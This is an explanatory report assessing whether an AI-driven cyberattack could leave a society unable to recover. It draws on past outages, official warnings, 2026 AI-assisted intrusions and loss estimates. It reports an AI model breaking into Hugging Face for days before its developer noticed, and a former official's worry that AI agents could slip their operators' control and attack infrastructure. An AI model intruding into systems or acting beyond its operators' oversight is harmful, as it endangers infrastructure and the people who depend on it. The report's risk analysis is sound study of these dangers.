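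Most of this wait is time in a queue, so it overstates how long a country would wait in an emergency. A manufacturer could build a replacement first and delay someone else's order, and governments could press it to do so. That would work for a few transformers, but if an event destroyed a hundred, factories could not build them all at once. The pace of replacement would depend on spare capacity, and transformer factories now have very little.

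Utilities keep spare transformers, and American utilities have several ways to share them. Since 2006, members of one industry programme have promised to sell spares to one another after a terrorist attack that leads the president to declare an emergency. A company called Grid Assurance keeps a stock for its subscribers. In 2012 the US government and industry tested an emergency transformer made in three smaller parts. Crews took it by road from St. Louis to Houston and had it running in under a week. In 2017 the Department of Energy advised against a government stockpile and favoured encouraging the industry to keep its own. A spare has to match the site's voltages and other properties, so only some of a country's spares would fit any one substation.

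A grid can also keep supplying customers after losing transformers. An attack in April 2013 damaged 17 of them at a substation near San Jose, California. The utility rerouted power, avoided a major blackout and repaired the substation in 27 days. The repair was fast because most of the transformers could be mended.

Ukraine has had a much harsher test. By early 2023 Russian strikes had damaged or destroyed more than 40 of the 94 most important high-voltage transformers in government-held territory, according to the United Nations Development Programme. Engineers repaired what they could, moved units between sites and installed donated equipment. Millions of people lived with daily power cuts, but the national grid kept working. The attacks continued during this work, but dozens of friendly countries sent equipment from grids that were not under attack.

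### Which losses were permanent

The clearest permanent losses were of data. Most CloudNordic customers never recovered what they had stored there, and South Korean officials gave up on recovering G-Drive. Every copy was exposed to the same attack at CloudNordic and to the same fire in South Korea. Some of the content survived in customers' own files or in the South Korean government's system for final documents.

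A few organisations also closed for good, including KNP and Lincoln College, which were both weak before they were attacked. Both failed after losing money and customers during their outages. Good backups could have shortened those outages but not entirely prevented them.

Every society in these cases eventually regained the services it lost. Ukrainians could register property again after a month, and Puerto Ricans had electricity again after 11 months. But the deaths in Puerto Rico are the strongest reason not to treat a grid's eventual return as evidence that the outage was tolerable.

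## The argument that an AI-driven cyberattack could be irrecoverable

Every society described so far regained the services it lost. But none of those outages came from an attacker using advanced AI, and some people think AI could break the pattern. Their warnings often run four claims together:

1. A major attack that relies on AI is likely soon.
2. Such an attack could stop several sectors of the economy for weeks.
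3. It could destroy some data or organisations for good.
4. A society might never regain some of its basic functions.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. For example, an attack next spring could close hospitals in three countries for a month, and every hospital could still reopen with its records intact.

### Who makes each claim

Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were planning for the backlash after a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water, and many insiders expected something major within six to 12 months. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's scenarios "are not treated as inevitable". Planning is also weak evidence of what a company expects. Banks have made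 similar plans, and Mills (2026), in *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"*, points out that operators of critical infrastructure are required to make them.

Governments and former officials have given similar timelines. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes a joint statement by the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand: "The timeline is not years, it is months". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed an open letter in August saying "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, told Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) that an attack of unprecedented scale was "assured", perhaps in one year or in five. In the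 same newsletter Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cyber defence agency, expected something less dramatic, "a quiet evolution of familiar tactics amplified by autonomy".

Financial regulators worry most about many firms failing together. In August, the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026), which coordinates national financial authorities, published a letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, to G20 finance ministers. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) quotes Bailey asking firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". Bailey also wanted them to be able to restore systems from "bare metal", meaning onto computers with nothing installed. Both requests concern severe outages from which firms can recover.

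The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, issued a rare formal warning. Its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) describes how attacks on shared suppliers could lead to "systemic disruption and loss of confidence in the financial system". Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, have described similar paths. Neither the ESRB nor the BIS economists estimate how long such a disruption would last.

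In *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, Andrew Faulhaber imagines the United States in 2030 with the power out, banks and petrol stations unusable, flights grounded and hospital generators running down. Faulhaber's advice is about getting through "the initial days".

Some private advice also assumes that services would return. *AI Experts Already Doomsday Prepping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Andreas Stuhlmüller, chief executive of the AI research company Elicit, recommended keeping a few weeks' spending in cash, along with weeks of food and water. Someone who stores a few weeks of cash expects to use a bank again afterwards.

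The British government has said that an attack could destroy data for good. Cabinet Office's *Malicious attack*, an entry from an earlier edition of the government's National Risk Register of emergencies to prepare for, describes an attack on a single organisation that processes financial transactions. The attack overwrites hard drives and encrypts an available backup. Systems are down for at least a week and partly down for a few more, while recovery takes months, with "permanent data loss or corruption a strong possibility". Martin reports that in a similar scenario in the 2026 register, restoration could take years. Both are "reasonable worst-case" scenarios, which leave out highly unlikely extremes, and the earlier one does not depend on AI. Some individual organisations, including CloudNordic customers, have already lost data permanently in attacks.

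None of these warnings includes the claim that a society might never recover. Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, came closest when he told Axios that an AI attack could be equivalent to several nuclear bombs and could "totally paralyze another country". But Axios summarised the worry about backups as one of preventing a timely recovery, which would mean a delay. The ESRB uses the word "permanent" to describe an increase in the risk of attacks, not the damage they would do.

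### What AI-assisted attacks did in 2026

The attacks of 2026 showed that AI had become good at breaking into computer systems. In July an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Sources told Bloomberg that the attack took hours and would have taken a human weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Other sources told Reuters that the hacking went on for days and that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

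Curi describes a campaign against South Korean financial organisations, in which an attacker allegedly used Chinese AI models to steal data on tens of thousands of bank customers. The banks' customers could presumably still make payments. In an autumn attack in France, intruders raised the temperature of refrigerators in hundreds of supermarkets to as much as 50°C, which spoiled food and started fires. The head of one chain, Intermarché, put its losses at tens of millions of euros in a day. Nobody has confirmed that the attackers used AI, though Landymore thinks it likely.

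In October, researchers using AI found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by millions of websites. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21. Mills reports that a security employee at Anthropic expected things to "get a lot worse before they get better", but also reports that banks said they had seen no evidence of a hack affecting customers' money or accounts.

Landymore cites a CrowdStrike report that AI-assisted attacks increased by nearly 90 percent in a year. This fits Easterly's description of AI as enlarging existing weaknesses, such as insecure software, rather than creating entirely new risks. Martin reported on September 1 that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had warned of greater risks for organisations that fell behind on security fixes. Software companies were issuing more fixes than before, but there was no sign yet of widespread attacks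 on the flaws they disclosed.

These accounts describe stolen data, spoiled stock and emergency software fixes, but no essential service that stayed down for weeks. They are limited evidence about future attacks, because criminals probably did not have the strongest models. The ESRB expects criminals to get comparable models eventually, through leaks, theft, open release or their own development.

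### The six premises

To show that a society might never recover, someone has to explain why everything that rescued earlier victims would fail. The strongest version of the argument has six premises:

1. Many systems fall at once.
2. Their backups fall too.
3. Attackers return faster than responders can remove them.
4. Repair staff and parts run out.
5. Each broken system needs another that is also broken.
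6. The harm done in the meantime is permanent.

The first five would make an outage longer, and each removes something that helped in the past, such as an undamaged supplier or a surviving copy of the data. They do not by themselves make an outage endless. The last is needed to turn a very long outage into a permanent loss.

### Many systems fall at once

*Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a paper by IMF staff (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), argues that the main danger is scale rather than new kinds of attack. Banks share operating systems, cloud services and free software components. If AI finds a flaw in one of these, attackers can use it against many banks in the same week, producing a common-mode failure. In testing, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company withheld from general release in April, found thousands of serious unknown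 flaws across every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

Attacks are also becoming cheap. In *A Mythos moment?*, a BIS paper from July 2026, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues estimate that a full attack on a company's network takes about 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. That would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. Attacking 1,000 companies once each would therefore cost $5 million to $10 million with Mythos. These costs are for each attempt, whether or not it succeeds. In tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each took over a simulated network completely in only some of their attempts. A cheaper model would probably succeed less often.

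Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm that investigated the Colonial attack, told Axios that a big attack would hit a few targets or one industry rather than everything, because using the best methods of attack on every possible target would waste them. An attacker who uses a secret flaw reveals it, and defenders then fix it. Companies also run different software. NotPetya did not affect Maersk's Linux servers and mainframes, and Adrian and colleagues note that AI is less effective against systems built for a single customer.

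Mandia's reasoning is weaker if AI makes new flaws easy to find, since an attacker then has less reason to save them. It also assumes that the attacker is in control. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, told Axios that a group might lose control of its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves), which could then attack infrastructure by accident. NotPetya, which arrived through a Ukrainian tax program, shut down port terminals in many other countries.

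Defenders can also cause simultaneous outages, as CrowdStrike did with one badly tested file. The ESRB points out that firms normally test a security fix before installing it. If AI reveals too many critical flaws at once, a bank has to choose between leaving some of them open and installing fixes with less testing.

Millions of computers could plausibly fail on the same day, because that has already happened. CrowdStrike's update crashed 8.5 million computers but left their data intact, while NotPetya destroyed computers at only about 7,000 companies. The argument depends on an attack as widespread as the CrowdStrike outage and as destructive as NotPetya, and no outage so far has been both.

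### Backups fall too

Panetta told Axios that AI could attack backup systems as well as the original target, and the British risk register also assumes that an available backup is lost. The assumption is realistic for a single victim. CloudNordic lost two sets of backups in one attack because the same administration network reached both.

But an attacker has to find every copy. AI may get better at breaking into connected storage, but it can't reach a tape on a shelf or a disconnected disk. Important records also exist in several places. After September 11, dealers rebuilt lost trades from each other's books, and both banks record a payment between them. To destroy a country's financial records, an attacker would have to erase the offline copies of hundreds of separate institutions, including some it didn't know about.

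A patient attacker might corrupt the copies instead. Suppose a bank copies its accounts every night and keeps each copy for 14 days. An intruder starts changing a few balances on March 1, and staff notice on March 31. Every copy the bank still has contains errors. If the bank had also kept a copy from February, it could slowly rebuild its accounts by replaying a month of payments from other banks' records. Eric Liebowitz, a security chief at the technology company Thales, told Axios that the first major AI attack might consist of this kind of subtle error, with AI systems making decisions that were "just slightly wrong" in areas such as fraud detection.

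Corruption also damages trust in records that are still correct. In the British scenario that Martin describes, people lose confidence in their balances and withdraw their money, which threatens the financial system. In Ireland in 1970, shopkeepers accepted cheques because they believed the accounts were safe. A bank that has restored its records would have to persuade customers that the records are right, and most customers can check at most their own account.

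Some firms could plausibly lose all copies of their records, and many could have to reconstruct weeks of records. It is much less plausible that a society would lose every copy of its essential records, because keeping a disconnected copy is simple and cheap, and AI does not make it harder.

### Attackers return faster than responders can remove them

The Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack*, a risk register entry about a retail bank, warns that fixing the original flaws is not enough if an intruder is already inside the network. AI could worsen this problem by speeding up the intruder. The ESRB says that AI can now turn a known flaw into a working attack in minutes or hours, which used to take experts days or weeks. Adrian and colleagues cite CrowdStrike's finding that in 2025 attackers took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to others on the network.

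A simple model shows what faster attackers would do to a recovery. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers, its staff can repair 500 a day, and each day attackers disable a fixed share of the working ones. The number of working computers settles where repairs equal new losses:

working computers = repairs per day ÷ share disabled per day

If attackers disable 10 percent of working computers a day, the number still working settles at 5,000. At 20 percent, it settles at 2,500. In both cases the outage never ends, even though staff work as hard as ever. If better defences cut the share to 5 percent, nearly all the computers work again.

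The model predicts that recovery never happens only if the share stays high forever. In practice the share should fall, because staff who repair a computer also close the flaw that let the attacker in. Defenders can use AI to find those flaws first. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, the monthly number of security fixes in the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos. Across all software, reports of critical flaws rose from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day after April 1, 2026. That count partly reflects the growth of the software industry. Each report also helps attackers until users install the fix, after which that flaw is closed.

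Staff can also rebuild systems offline. Maersk shut down its network, designed a better-protected version of Windows, and checked each new server before using it. An attacker abroad can't get back into a network that is disconnected from the internet, however good their AI is. An attack that took down most of a country's networks would also cut off the attacker's access, so further damage would have to come from software they had left behind.

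A disconnected bank can't make payments, though, so it has to reconnect at some point, perhaps while attackers still have an advantage. Aldasoro and colleagues think the costs may favour attackers, because a defender has to protect every system all the time and an attacker needs only one way in. The ESRB also expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short to medium term, but it describes this period as a transition, with the benefits to defenders arriving gradually over the next few years. That would support a prediction of repeated outages for several years, with some restorations having to be redone, but not a prediction that attackers will keep winning for ever.

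### What weakened cryptography would do to repairs

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography matters to recovery because computers use it to determine what to trust.

When a technician rebuilds a computer, it downloads software and checks the publisher's digital signature, a number that only the publisher should be able to produce but that anyone can verify. Banks use similar checks on payment instructions. If an attacker could forge signatures, a rebuilt computer might accept the attacker's software as genuine, and technicians who had wiped every machine could unknowingly let the attacker back in. Maersk sent installation files over other companies' networks to offices around the world, and those files would have been unsafe to use if an attacker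 could have forged their signatures.

The announcement is a long way from that. The two companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which NIST approved to resist attacks by future quantum computers. They did not name the weak algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them protect signatures. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) took the statement as a strong sign that no collapse was imminent. Even so, *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets, although no system had failed.

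The remedy is to switch to the new standards, and both companies plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027. It is much better to switch before an attack, because a computer that receives its new cryptography in an update signed the old way still depends on the old signature. If that signature could no longer be trusted, someone would have to deliver the software by hand, or read out a short code over the telephone so that the recipient could check the file against it. Both methods would work, but they would be slow.

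The new standards might also fail. In July researchers at Anthropic used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed for the post-quantum era, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). No working system relied on HAWK. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks the world is lucky that AI learned to break codes while everyone was already choosing new ones. He says this would not hold if AI broke all the mathematical problems behind the new codes, or if we live in "Minicrypt", a world where public-key cryptography is impossible.

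In Minicrypt, an imaginary world described by the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo, two people who already share a secret key can send each other coded messages, but strangers cannot safely agree on a key over an open line. Buying from an unfamiliar website would be very difficult. But digital signatures would still be possible, and banks could send one another keys by courier. So even in Minicrypt, a country could check its software and make payments between banks, at a higher cost.

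### Repair staff and parts run out

Maersk could not hire enough specialists in 2017, although NotPetya had hit only a small fraction of the world's companies. The US government's cyber defence agency lost more than a third of its staff in 2025, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025). By contrast, many corporate security leaders have large budgets, but Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* (2026) reports that they have so much to weigh up that they are failing to act.

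Repairing the machines hit by the CrowdStrike outage would have taken 50,000 technicians a little over five days. If the update had erased the disks and each machine had needed three hours instead of 15 minutes, they would have needed about 64 days. With ten times as many machines, 85 million, they would have needed about 640 days.

Technicians would repair the most important machines first, though. If a tenth of the 85 million machines ran the essential services, technicians could finish those in the first 64 days. Owners could also buy new laptops, as Maersk did, until the shops ran out. But the calculation assumes that technicians have clean installation files, a working identity directory and a way to travel, and an attack on many sectors could take away all three.

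AI could also do part of the repair. Adrian and colleagues say AI can help sort alerts, isolate infected computers and decide what to restore first. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* calls for AI defences that watch constantly and fix weaknesses before attackers can use them. An AI with detailed information about a company's systems could help ordinary employees do work that would otherwise need a specialist, which would ease the kind of shortage Maersk faced.

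This help has two limits. Most powerful AI models run in the data centres of a few companies, so a victim without power or an internet connection could not use them. Adrian and colleagues warn that dependence on a small number of AI and cloud companies could itself cause many firms to fail together. An organisation would be safer if it kept a model on its own equipment, with an independent power supply. Software also can't press the keys on a computer that won't start, and in the CrowdStrike outage the slow part was doing this by hand.

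Replacement parts are a problem only if an attack ruins equipment, and most attacks have damaged data instead. The French supermarkets show that intruders can do physical harm through a machine's controls. Refrigerators are easy to replace, but a large transformer could take years to arrive if factories worked at their normal speed. An attack that ruined hundreds of transformers would be the strongest case for this premise. It would have to get past the protective devices at each site, and evidence from Ukraine shows that a grid can keep partly working after losing many transformers to missiles.

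### Each system needs another that is also down

Power stations need telephone networks to coordinate a restart, and telephone networks need electricity. Banks need both, and the companies that deliver generator fuel rely on banks for payment. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) calls a national power cut highly unlikely but says it could set off a "domino effect" across water, communications and transport. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* describes a similar risk in finance, where an attack on a shared supplier does more damage when its customers cannot easily find another.

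These effects get worse when recovery takes longer. In *Short-Circuiting Short-Term Funding*, Kahn, Karunamuni and Paddrik (2026) simulated outages at big lenders in the American repo market, where firms borrow overnight against securities. They found that an outage at certain lenders could disrupt more than $100 billion of funding, and that a slower recovery increased the strain on the other lenders.

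Systems that depend on each other in a loop can still be restarted if one of them can run without the others. Suppose a telephone exchange needs mains power, and the local power station needs the exchange to talk to the control room. If neither has a backup, neither can start first. If the exchange has a generator and two days of diesel, engineers have two days to start the power station, which can then supply the exchange. If the power station's staff have radios, they don't need the exchange at all. Black-start power stations, which can start without power from the grid, helped Spain and Portugal restart their grids within a day.

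Those plans may fail when several sectors are down together. Batteries and diesel run out, and a neighbouring country may have no power to share. Colonial found that many of the employees who knew how to run its pipeline by hand had retired. Faulhaber expects an attack on several sectors to disrupt the communications that officials need to organise a response, and he proposes a physical operations centre where they could meet in person. At a discussion described by the New York Fed, speakers said financial firms should practise working under degraded conditions, and the economist Patricia Mosser said she would put any extra effort into resilience and recovery.

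Dependence between sectors is a good reason to expect a slow and uneven recovery, and it makes the first few days, while the batteries last, especially important. But recovery would be impossible only if every loop of dependence lacked an independent link and engineers failed to build one, for example by trucking in a generator.

### The harm done in the meantime is permanent

People die in long outages, and restoring service cannot undo those deaths. Faulhaber's scenario includes ventilators that stop when hospital generators fail. Michael Sulmeyer, a former US defence official, told Axios that it was a very small step for criminals to have AI pick out vulnerable hospitals and take them offline. In the six months after Hurricane Maria, Puerto Rico had almost 3,000 more deaths than expected.

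An outage can also cause institutions to fail. Banks might fail if customers doubted their balances and withdrew their money. Mills reports one economist's suggestion that AI agents could cause a bank run by moving users' cash into accounts that pay more interest, leaving officials less time to react than when customers queue at a branch. Central banks could lend to solvent banks, as the Federal Reserve did in 2001, if they could tell which banks were solvent.

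A country that has lost thousands of people and several banks can still have electricity, courts and a currency a year later, even though the deaths and bankruptcies are permanent losses to people, companies and families.

The best reply is that enough harm could destroy the ability to rebuild. If water and food stopped reaching cities, the engineers who repair the grid would leave or die along with everyone else, and those who remained would be looking for food. Past some point, the outage would prevent its own repair. According to the British guide, a water outage that affected hundreds of thousands of people or lasted for weeks or months could overwhelm the normal response, and officials might consider moving people to places with water.

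Whether a society reaches that point depends on how soon some basic service returns. Full recovery can take years without threatening people's survival if some water, food and fuel arrive within days. Stuhlmüller's advice makes sense because a household with three weeks of water can outlast a two-week failure. In the cases described earlier, some basic service usually came back long before full recovery, and undamaged places sent help. Even in Puerto Rico's long blackout, generators and supplies from outside kept most people alive.

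The argument for irrecoverable loss therefore needs an attack that blocks even emergency supplies for weeks, across an area so large that nobody outside it can help. Trucks, wells and hand pumps would have to be out of use as well as computers. Faulhaber's scenario, the most detailed of these warnings, covers the first days of an attack and does not explain how supplies could stay blocked for weeks.

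## How well calibrated claims of cyber catastrophe are

Few public warnings about AI-driven cyberattacks can be checked afterwards, because scoring a claim requires a defined event, a date and a probability. Michael Hayden's warning of an "assured" attack of unprecedented scale amounts to a probability of 100 percent and a deadline of 2031. But Hayden did not define "unprecedented scale", so two people could disagree in 2031 about whether the prediction had come true.

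### What it takes to score a claim

The Brier score, a common measure of a forecast, is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an attack never comes, someone who gave it a 20 percent chance scores 0.2² = 0.04, and someone who gave it 90 percent scores 0.81. If the attack does come, their scores are 0.64 and 0.01.

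Calibration can be judged only over many forecasts, because even a good forecaster is sometimes unlucky. Rare disasters give few chances to check. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, there is a 74 percent chance that it won't happen in the next 30 years. People who forecast such events have to be judged partly on their forecasts of smaller, more frequent events, and partly on how their numbers compare with the past.

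Surnow, in *Who Pays?*, a CSIS article on the economics of AI-assisted attacks, opens with a typical warning: "AI-powered cyberattacks could cost economies billions." It gives no date, and "could" fits any probability above zero. "Billions" covers both a $2 billion loss, which has happened many times, and a $900 billion loss, which never has. It is also unclear how much AI an attack needs to count as "AI-powered", since any criminal can ask a chatbot for help. A version that could be scored might read:

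There is a 10 percent chance that a single cyberattack beginning in 2027 will cause at least $10 billion in losses worldwide and that investigators will report that AI systems carried out most of the break-in. The loss figure is the median of the estimates published by the end of 2028.

The 10 percent is only an illustration, and Surnow's advice about legal liability doesn't depend on a particular number. But a bank needs one to decide how much to spend on spare servers.

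How well calibrated a claim of catastrophe is also depends on the threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, set the threshold for catastrophic economic harm at $20 billion a year. One anonymous respondent objected that attacks involving AI already cost far more than that. If so, losses have already passed the threshold without most people noticing. Insurers also use "catastrophe" for modest events. The insurance researcher Tom Johansmeyer points out in *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026) that the United States has about 70 property catastrophes a year, most of them small.

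### Decades of cyber-doom

In *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, the communication scholar Sean Lawson studied older warnings that took the form of hypothetical stories, in which a cyberattack brings down critical infrastructure and leads to heavy economic losses or even the collapse of a civilisation. The supposed attacker kept changing. American specialists worried about foreign spies in the 1980s, terrorists in the 1990s, then hostile states, and terrorists again after September 11, 2001. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Saddam Hussein's government was also thought capable of cyberwar.

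Lawson judged stories of cyber catastrophe unrealistic, drawing on military history and the sociology of disasters. Between the world wars, many strategists expected bombing to break a country's will and economy quickly, but German arms production kept rising until mid-1944 despite heavy bombing. Disaster sociologists have found that mass panic is rare and that neighbours usually carry out the first rescues. Johansmeyer (2025) compared several blackouts and found no significant civil unrest. New York's 1977 blackout is a well-known exception. Looting was widespread, and power returned the next day.

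This is good evidence that society doesn't fall apart during blackouts. It is weaker evidence about outages that last for months, because there have been so few. Lawson didn't give a probability of collapse either, so the judgement "unrealistic" is as hard to score as the warnings Lawson criticises.

### What past attacks cost

*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 cyber events from 1998 to 2024 that affected many victims and cost at least $800 million each in 2025 prices. One of them, the CrowdStrike outage, was an accident. Their losses total about $356 billion over 27 years, not much more than the $320 billion that natural disasters cost in 2024 alone. Johansmeyer concludes that there has been no "world- or society-changing cyber attack".

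About 82 percent of the losses came before 2005, mostly from worms, which are malicious programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004 account for about $73 billion each. Recent events look much smaller: the four that Johansmeyer added in The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* cost $5.7 billion together.

The early figures are poor, as Johansmeyer admits. Many come from popular articles that list the worst viruses in history without explaining their numbers. For SoBig, MyDoom and Klez, three of the costliest, Johansmeyer chose figures that matched those of mi2g, a consultancy that critics accused of spreading fear. Published estimates for one 1998 virus ranged from $250 million to "several billion", and Johansmeyer called the choice of $1 billion "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

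John Halstead and Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) are harsher. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), they note that damage estimates for SoBig at one congressional hearing in 2003 ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. They also report that where sources disagreed, Johansmeyer's earlier work used the higher estimate, to show that even high figures were less alarming than people claimed.

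The true losses were probably lower than the estimates, which makes the conclusion about society-changing attacks safer but undermines the claim that attacks have become less severe. If SoBig cost $500 million at the time, or about $1 billion in today's money, it barely belongs on the list, and much of the apparent decline since 2004 could come from exaggerated early estimates.

### The bill for NotPetya

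Estimates of the damage from NotPetya range from $3 billion to $57 billion, including the White House's $10 billion. Halstead and Righetti found only one academic study that explained its method, by Crosignani and colleagues in 2023. It added up $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight large victims, then compared those firms' customers and suppliers with similar companies that had no connection to the attack. Firms further down the supply chain had lost another $7.3 billion in revenue, for a total of $9.1 billion.

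This total could be too high, because rivals may have picked up some of the lost sales. It could also be too low, because it leaves out governments and Ukrainian companies, and Ukraine had about three-quarters of the infections. Halstead and Righetti added these and got about $17 billion. They got $2.6 billion when they started instead from a Ukrainian minister's claim that the attack cost 0.5 percent of the country's output. They settled on roughly $10 billion, about 0.01 percent of world output.

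Estimates for WannaCry, a ransomware worm released a month before NotPetya, also vary. Eling, in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, cites about $8 billion, Johansmeyer uses $4 billion, and Halstead and Righetti think $1 billion to $4 billion is credible.

Both attacks could have been far worse. WannaCry checked whether a certain web address existed and stopped encrypting files if it did. A researcher noticed this and registered the address about seven hours into the attack. Until then, the number of infected computers had been doubling roughly every 1.2 hours. If that had continued for 13 more hours and damage had risen in proportion, the attack would have cost $3.9 trillion. Halstead and Righetti reject that figure because defenders would have disconnected their networks, and because a company that has already stopped work loses little more when its remaining computers fail. They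 estimate that a worst-case version of either worm in 2017 would have cost about $100 billion.

Past losses may understate the risk, since an alert researcher may have kept a $4 billion attack from becoming a $100 billion one. But even $100 billion is well below what natural disasters cost in an ordinary recent year.

### Scenarios from the insurance industry

Insurers' scenarios involve much larger losses than any on record. In a 2015 scenario from Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, attackers damage generators and black out part of the eastern United States. The blackout covers 15 states and Washington, D.C., and leaves 93 million people without power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Fortune (2017) reported a scenario by Lloyd's and the modelling firm Cyence about an attack on cloud services. The University of Delaware's *Concerted Global Cyber Attack Could Disrupt Global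 Economy* describes "Bashe", a fictional ransomware attack that reaches 600,000 businesses in a day. Johansmeyer cites the largest scenario, a 2023 study for Lloyd's of an attack on the global financial system.

| Event | Estimated loss | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | $1–8 billion | Yes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion | Yes |
| Attack on cloud services | $53 billion on average, up to $121 billion | No |
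| "Bashe" ransomware | Almost $200 billion | No |
| Blackout in the eastern US | $243 billion to more than $1 trillion | No |
| Attack on the global financial system | $3.5 trillion over five years | No |

The largest scenario is 350 times as costly as NotPetya. Insurers write scenarios to test whether they could pay claims, not to predict what will happen, so a large loss doesn't make a scenario wrong. But we can't judge how well calibrated these figures are without a probability. Guy Carpenter and CyberCube (2019) gave one, estimating a 1 percent chance each year that American insurers would pay at least $14.6 billion for cyber catastrophes. The total economic loss would be larger, since much of the damage is uninsured.

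Even in the $3.5 trillion scenario, the economy recovers. The loss averages $700 billion a year over five years, less than 1 percent of world output.

The insurer Munich Re and the modelling firm CyberCube surveyed 93 cybersecurity experts about extreme events. According to ASIS International's *Global Catastrophic Malware Attack Would Be Shocking, Not Impossible, Study Suggests*, many would not be surprised by another attack on the scale of WannaCry or NotPetya. They thought it would be surprising for malware to infect 10 percent of the world's computers and shocking, but possible, for it to infect 25 percent. These answers can't be scored for calibration because "shocking" could mean a chance of 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000.

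The experts considered cloud outages of hours to a few days plausible and longer ones unlikely. They estimated that a one-day outage of a company's most important cloud provider could cost it 1 percent of its annual revenue, or more than three and a half days' sales. Half of them said a five-day outage would cost at least seven times as much, which is about 25 days' sales. Losses that grow faster than the length of the outage would fit what happened at Delta, where cancelled flights kept creating more work.

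### What a $100 billion attack on the grid would take

In GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, Matthew van der Merwe estimates that a grid attack costing $100 billion would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week. That is $143 per person per day, well over half of what the average American produces in a day.

No recorded cyberattack has come close to catastrophic scale. Van der Merwe estimates the gap at a factor of about 10,000. As a rough check, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid cut off 225,000 customers for up to six hours, or at most 1.35 million customer-hours. A hundred million people without power for a week is 16.8 billion person-hours, over 12,000 times as much. Counting people instead of customers in Ukraine would lower that ratio somewhat, because a customer is often a whole household.

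Van der Merwe considered two ways attackers could cause such a blackout. They could physically damage critical equipment, or they could set off a cascade, in which each failure overloads the next part of the grid, and then prevent power from being restored. The main limit seems to be operational capacity, meaning the ability to combine many skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. Neither method depends on a single difficult technical step that AI might suddenly make easy.

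The strongest states may already be able to carry out a cyberattack that causes $100 billion in losses, but outside a war they have good reason to fear retaliation. Van der Merwe therefore concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safety measures at AI companies. An attack causing $10 billion in losses looks much easier and might be a better threshold.

The weakest point in van der Merwe's argument is the assumption that operational capacity will stay scarce, because teams of AI agents might take over the work of planning and running many skilled tasks at once. Van der Merwe answers that AI able to help unskilled attackers this much would probably create more serious risks in other fields. That is a reason for AI companies to watch those fields first, but it doesn't make the grid attack less likely. The argument about retaliation is also weak if two major powers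 are already at war.

### Forecasts with numbers attached

In 2025 and early 2026, Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. Each round had 17 to 21 respondents. They estimated the chance that a worm that destroys or encrypts data would cause at least $10 billion in damage during 2026. The question was close to ideal for scoring because it specified an event and a date and asked for a probability.

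Assuming AI stopped improving, the median expert answered about 12 percent and the median superforecaster about 5 percent. The medians rose to 41 percent and 15 percent when respondents assumed instead that freely available AI would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write "elite exploits", which break into widely used software without the user doing anything.

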